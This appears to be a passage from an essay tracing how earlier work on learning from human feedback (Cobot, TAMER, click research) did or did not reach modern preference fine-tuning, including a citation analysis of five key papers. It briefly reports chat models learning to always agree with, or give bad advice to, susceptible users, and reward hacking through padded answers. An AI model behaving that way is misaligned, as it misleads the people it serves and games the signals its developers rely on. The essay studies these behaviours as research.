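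### One reward model or many

Meta trained one heart model on all users' reactions. A pooled model like this gives the most influence to the people who react most, which Cobot's designers wanted to avoid. If 70% of users like a cheerful tone and 30% can't stand it, the 30% get it too, unless the conversation shows which group a user belongs to.

After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged the problem, saying that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It already let users write their own instructions and was planning to offer a choice of personalities. These options let people say what they want, so the system doesn't have to infer it from their reactions. They don't require a separate reward model for each person, and OpenAI's posts don't describe any such models.

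As in LambdaMOO, only the most enthusiastic users would give enough feedback to train a model of their own. User S gave Cobot 69 pieces of feedback, which were enough for it to learn a moderate preference among nine actions. A person who gives one heart per thousand replies would have to receive 69,000 replies to give as many, which would take almost four years at 50 replies a day.

Training by group needs less feedback from each person. Cursor is exploring versions of its model for particular organizations or kinds of work. Programmers at one company often share coding conventions, and their combined reactions may be enough to learn from.

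Cobot's separate models kept User M's love of roll calls from affecting everyone else in the Living Room, but they also gave User M more and more of what User M rewarded. This hardly mattered for Cobot, because roll calls are a harmless word game. A chat model trained separately for someone who rewards agreement, however, could end up never disagreeing with them, in a private conversation where nobody else can object. Williams and colleagues expect the behaviour they found to get worse if developers train a separate version for each user.

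Pooling doesn't remove this risk, because their model learned from everyone's reactions together and still treated the susceptible 2% differently. Cobot had to keep a separate model for each person to treat people differently, but a language model can do so with one set of parameters because people reveal so much about themselves in conversation.

A developer could use each user's feedback to adjust matters of taste, such as length and tone, while applying the same standards of accuracy and safety to everyone. Meta's separate reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety would be a starting point, if the heart model varied from person to person and the other two did not. The developer would have to test the system's advice separately for different kinds of users, since an average over all of them could hide bad advice to the 2%.

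## How much of the earlier work reached alignment research

Developers who train chat models on hearts and thumbs-up ratings face problems that Cobot's designers planned for in 2000. These developers may have read about Cobot, heard about it from a colleague, or recognized the same problems on their own. Reference lists and career histories can show which of these was possible, but rarely what a particular person knew.

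### What five papers cite

Five papers mark the main steps towards current preference fine-tuning. Three are the 2017 study of Atari games and simulated robots, the InstructGPT paper and the DPO paper. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described an early assistant from Anthropic.

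| | Preference-based reinforcement learning | Interactive shaping | Active learning | Clicks and recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | source of the basic approach | TAMER and COACH, as less similar work | ways to choose comparisons | none |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up | none | none | source of reward modelling, and an example of a bad objective |
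| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up | none | none | none |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | none | none | none | none |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | other ways to learn from comparisons | none | one method, as an example of reward learning | theory of learning from pairwise choices |

None of the five papers cites Crayons, machine teaching or the work on mixed-initiative systems. Eric Horvitz appears in the DPO paper's reference list, but only as a co-author of a 2023 paper on experiments with GPT-4.

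Alignment papers cited less of the older work between 2017 and 2022. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues began their review with ten papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. Ouyang and colleagues, in the InstructGPT paper, traced the method back only as far as Christiano's paper. Bai and colleagues cited the summarization and InstructGPT papers but not Christiano's, which they obviously knew about, since Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote it as well as Bai's. Researchers often cite only the latest version of a method, so a missing reference is weak evidence that they hadn't read the original.

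The InstructGPT paper has a similar gap. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. But they don't cite the 2020 study of recommenders that learn to influence their later visitors, even though Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT project's two leaders, co-wrote it.

### Why Christiano's group set TAMER aside

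Christiano and colleagues knew the work on interactive shaping and explained why they hadn't built on it. COACH learned only during sessions in which a trainer gave feedback, whereas an Atari agent needs thousands of hours of play. TAMER, like their own system, learned a model of the trainer's reward, but only on much simpler tasks that an agent could learn quickly.

These are good reasons not to use the algorithms, but they don't apply to the same researchers' findings about how people train, such as that trainers tend to praise more than they punish.

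Christiano's group hid the end of each Atari game from the agent, so that play seemed to continue forever. In the robotics tasks, they replaced endings with penalties, for example when a robot fell over. Removing the endings resembles Knox and Stone's remedy for agents that put off finishing a task, but Christiano's group did it so that the agent would learn only from people. An agent can otherwise learn something about the task from when an episode ends.

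They cite Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, which tested continuing tasks, but not in connection with this choice. They may have remembered the remedy or arrived at the same design for their own reason.

### From search results to reward models

Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modelling came from learning to rank, the study of how to order search results. They cite two papers by Thorsten Joachims on learning from clicks. One is the eye-tracking study, which they cite for the method without discussing its finding that people tend to click on whatever the search engine puts first.

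They also give YouTube as an example of a system that promotes clickbait, citing the 2016 paper on its recommender, but the system in that paper ranked videos by watch time instead of clicks.

The penalty for straying from the starting model is also linked to implicit feedback. Stiennon and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on learning people's implicit preferences in dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues cite two other papers by Jaques for the same formula.

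The DPO paper also discusses dueling bandits, a problem that Joachims and others developed partly for comparing search engines. The learner repeatedly offers two options and finds out only which one won. Dueling-bandit theory can handle preferences that don't fit on a single scale. Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. In dueling-bandit theory, the goal is instead a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, called a von Neumann winner. Choosing each answer a third of the time achieves this. Against A, for example, it wins (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 50% of the time, counting A against itself as an even match.

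Rafailov and colleagues mention this idea but build DPO on a single scale. They also note that dueling bandits receive new choices as they learn, while language models usually learn from a fixed set. A citation can therefore show that a group knew an idea without showing that the idea affected the method.

### Researchers who worked in several fields

Brad Knox developed TAMER with Peter Stone and later led the studies of what people's comparisons measure, which Stone also worked on. Knox also worked on training chat models to ask clarifying questions. Before TAMER, Stone had co-written the 2000 paper on Cobot.

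Knox and Stone's recent work draws on language-model research. The 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which both co-wrote, cites Christiano's, Ouyang's and Bai's papers. Citations in the other direction are rarer. Of the five papers in the table, only Christiano's cites TAMER.

Leike took a different route to preference learning. In 2016, he, David Krueger and others presented a paper at a workshop on interactive learning machines about agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their reward. Christiano and colleagues, including Leike, cited it the next year when they discussed better ways to choose comparisons. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learned reward models as a general approach to alignment. Lambert and colleagues trace the use of human feedback with language models to that proposal. The recommender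 study followed in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022.

Joachims's work connects the fields, although Joachims didn't work on any of the five papers. After researching clicks and dueling bandits, Joachims co-wrote a 2013 paper on robot arms that use people's preferences to improve their movements. The DPO paper cites it as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning.

These careers make it harder to argue that the fields had no contact. But one team member's knowledge doesn't always affect what the team builds. Leike helped lead the InstructGPT project, and his work on recommenders shows that he understood how a system might change its users, but nothing in the InstructGPT paper shows that this understanding influenced the training.

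### The 2014 warning

Amershi and three colleagues warned in a 2014 article that researchers in different fields were studying the same kind of system under different names. Search researchers wrote about relevance feedback, roboticists wrote about programming by demonstration or socially guided machine learning, and others wrote about "debugging" programs that had learned from data. The four had worked on image search, robots, interactive shaping and text classifiers. They thought the variety of names kept researchers from noticing one another's progress and could "potentially lead to duplicate work".

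Later cases fit this prediction. Kulesza's group called shifting definitions "concept evolution", and Shankar's group called a similar problem "criteria drift". Knox and Stone wrote about "positive circuits", while researchers who found language models padding their answers called it "reward hacking". A search for the newer term would probably miss the older paper. That makes it plausible that the different names caused the duplication, but doesn't prove it.

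Amershi and colleagues named Amazon, Netflix and Pandora as familiar examples of interactive machine learning, because people could tell those services what they liked. But in a footnote they excluded systems that learn from people who aren't consciously teaching them, such as websites that adapt to clicks. Although they wanted a common language for work on learning from people, they left out the research on clicks that Stiennon's group would credit six years later.

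### Inheritance through preference-based reinforcement learning

By one account, the important lessons of the earlier work reached alignment research through preference-based reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues describe language-model training as a convergence of work on reinforcement learning for language models and work on learning from human preferences. For the latter, they cite Christiano's paper and a paper on a robot that learned to hand things to people.

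The best argument for this view is that a method can succeed without a long reference list. Christiano's group asked people for comparisons because they found these more consistent than scores. Anyone who copies their system also copies that decision, even if they don't know the reason.

This explains well how the method of learning a reward from comparisons survived. It can't explain how much knowledge about people would have been passed on, because most early experiments in preference-based reinforcement learning used programs in place of human experts. Unlike people, those programs didn't get bored, change their minds or try to encourage the agent, so researchers could learn little about these behaviors from the experiments.

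Even the researchers' own lessons didn't always carry over smoothly from one project to the next. Christiano's group found in 2017 that feedback needs to continue throughout training. A 2019 OpenAI project also collected comparisons during training, but its labellers and researchers disagreed about what made a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues therefore switched to sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining between them, one of two changes meant to improve the labels. Christiano led that team, so it knew of the earlier result and accepted less current feedback in exchange for better data.

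Two years later, Bai and colleagues were updating their models about once a week with new comparisons. They found that this helped in a controlled test that held the amount of data equal. They cited neither Christiano's 2017 result nor DAgger. Two of Bai's coauthors, Amodei and Brown, had also helped to write the 2017 paper, so this was probably not a rediscovery.

### Lessons lost between two fields

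Amershi and colleagues thought machine learning and human-computer interaction needed each other, but they describe a difference in habits that could have kept the fields apart. When people give noisy answers, machine learning researchers tend to design algorithms that tolerate the noise, while researchers in human-computer interaction try to design ways of asking that produce less of it.

Lambert and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning inherited "vestigial assumptions" from control theory, which remain as blind spots when the reward stands for human preferences. For example, training treats preferences as stable, although they change over time and people may answer differently after labelling many examples in a row. The paper also cites evidence from human-computer interaction that the way a screen displays options affects which one people prefer.

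Ouyang and colleagues provide some support for the idea that this knowledge was lost. They call the design of labelling interfaces "an interesting human-computer interaction problem" but cite no research from that field on it. They also call for research on how instructions and interfaces affect labels. Lambert and colleagues ask how repeated labelling changes people's preferences. Kulesza's study of experts who labelled the same web pages twice had partly answered this nine years earlier.

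The laboratories did study their labellers. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, and that beyond a certain length, the time they took rose steadily with clip length. To avoid wasting people's time, the researchers chose clips at about the length where that steady rise began.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities that were easy to miss after reading the post. They also ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. In one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%).

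Machine learning researchers did pay attention to the people supplying their data, and they worked out much of what they needed by trial and error. As a result, they probably solved the problems they noticed, such as misunderstood instructions, but not those they had no reason to look for. Gradual change in a labeller's standards is one such problem, because the labeller may look competent on any given day.

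It is also unclear how much the older literature would have helped. Lambert and colleagues attribute the scarcity of references to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, mainly to the path engineers took to a stable method. Much of the research on interactive systems may have been neglected in the same way, without anyone having considered and rejected it.

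### Whether the old results still apply

Alignment researchers may also have had good reasons to ignore much of the earlier work. TAMER used weighted sums of features, and many studies of human teachers had a few dozen participants and a task on a small grid. Ouyang and colleagues presented their work as a move from small artificial problems to systems that real customers used.

Bai and colleagues supply the strongest evidence for this view. In their experiments, training on human feedback made small language models worse at a wide range of tests but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at tests given without worked examples. They warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. If a result can reverse between two sizes of the same kind of model, there is considerable reason to doubt that a 2009 finding about a simple Tetris-playing program applies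 to large language models.

The case is stronger where models or programs, rather than people, give the feedback. Researchers can query a judge model repeatedly without annoying anyone, and a program that checks mathematics answers doesn't skew its feedback to encourage the learner. Uncertainty sampling is one technique that this change appears to have superseded, at least where models supply the labels.

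But the argument is much stronger for findings about learning programs than for findings about people. Pretraining hasn't changed how people respond to flattery or how their standards shift as they read. Some findings about rewards have also held beyond the simple programs in which researchers first saw them. Language models padded their answers to collect step scores for much the same reason that Knox and Stone's agents avoided the goal. Those language models had at most 7 billion parameters, though, so Bai's warning applies to the newer evidence too.

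Replacing people with a judge model doesn't remove every human problem either. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from one trained with PPO:

| Judge | Share of comparisons won by DPO |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| GPT-4, asked which summary was better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked to consider conciseness | 54% |

With the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Changing the question changed which model won, although chance could account for part of the difference. The wording of the question had also mattered when Hatgis-Kessell's group asked people to compare paths on a grid.

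A developer can't tell in advance which old results will hold when conditions have changed, so those results need new tests. None of the five papers reports such a test for the findings about praise, changing definitions or the timing of questions, so there is no sign that their authors had examined these findings and found them irrelevant.

### Recent links

Some newer work does connect the fields. In 2026, papers on distillation cited DAgger, and papers on rewards for reasoning cited Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem about potential-based shaping. Shaikh's group used Horvitz's work on interruptions when they studied how rarely chat models check their understanding. Ziems and colleagues' 2026 survey treats language model design as a matter of both human-computer interaction and machine learning.

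DAgger and potential-based shaping may have reached alignment research because each has a name, a formula and a guarantee that another researcher can reuse in a few lines. Stiennon and colleagues cited DAgger in 2020, in a sentence about models that go wrong when they encounter their own unfamiliar text. A finding that people improve their labels when they can group doubtful cases is harder to reuse, because somebody has to build an interface, hire labellers and measure whether it helps.

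Ouyang and colleagues named the design of labelling interfaces as an open problem in 2022. Shi's group worked on this in 2025 with an interface that splits answers into claims.
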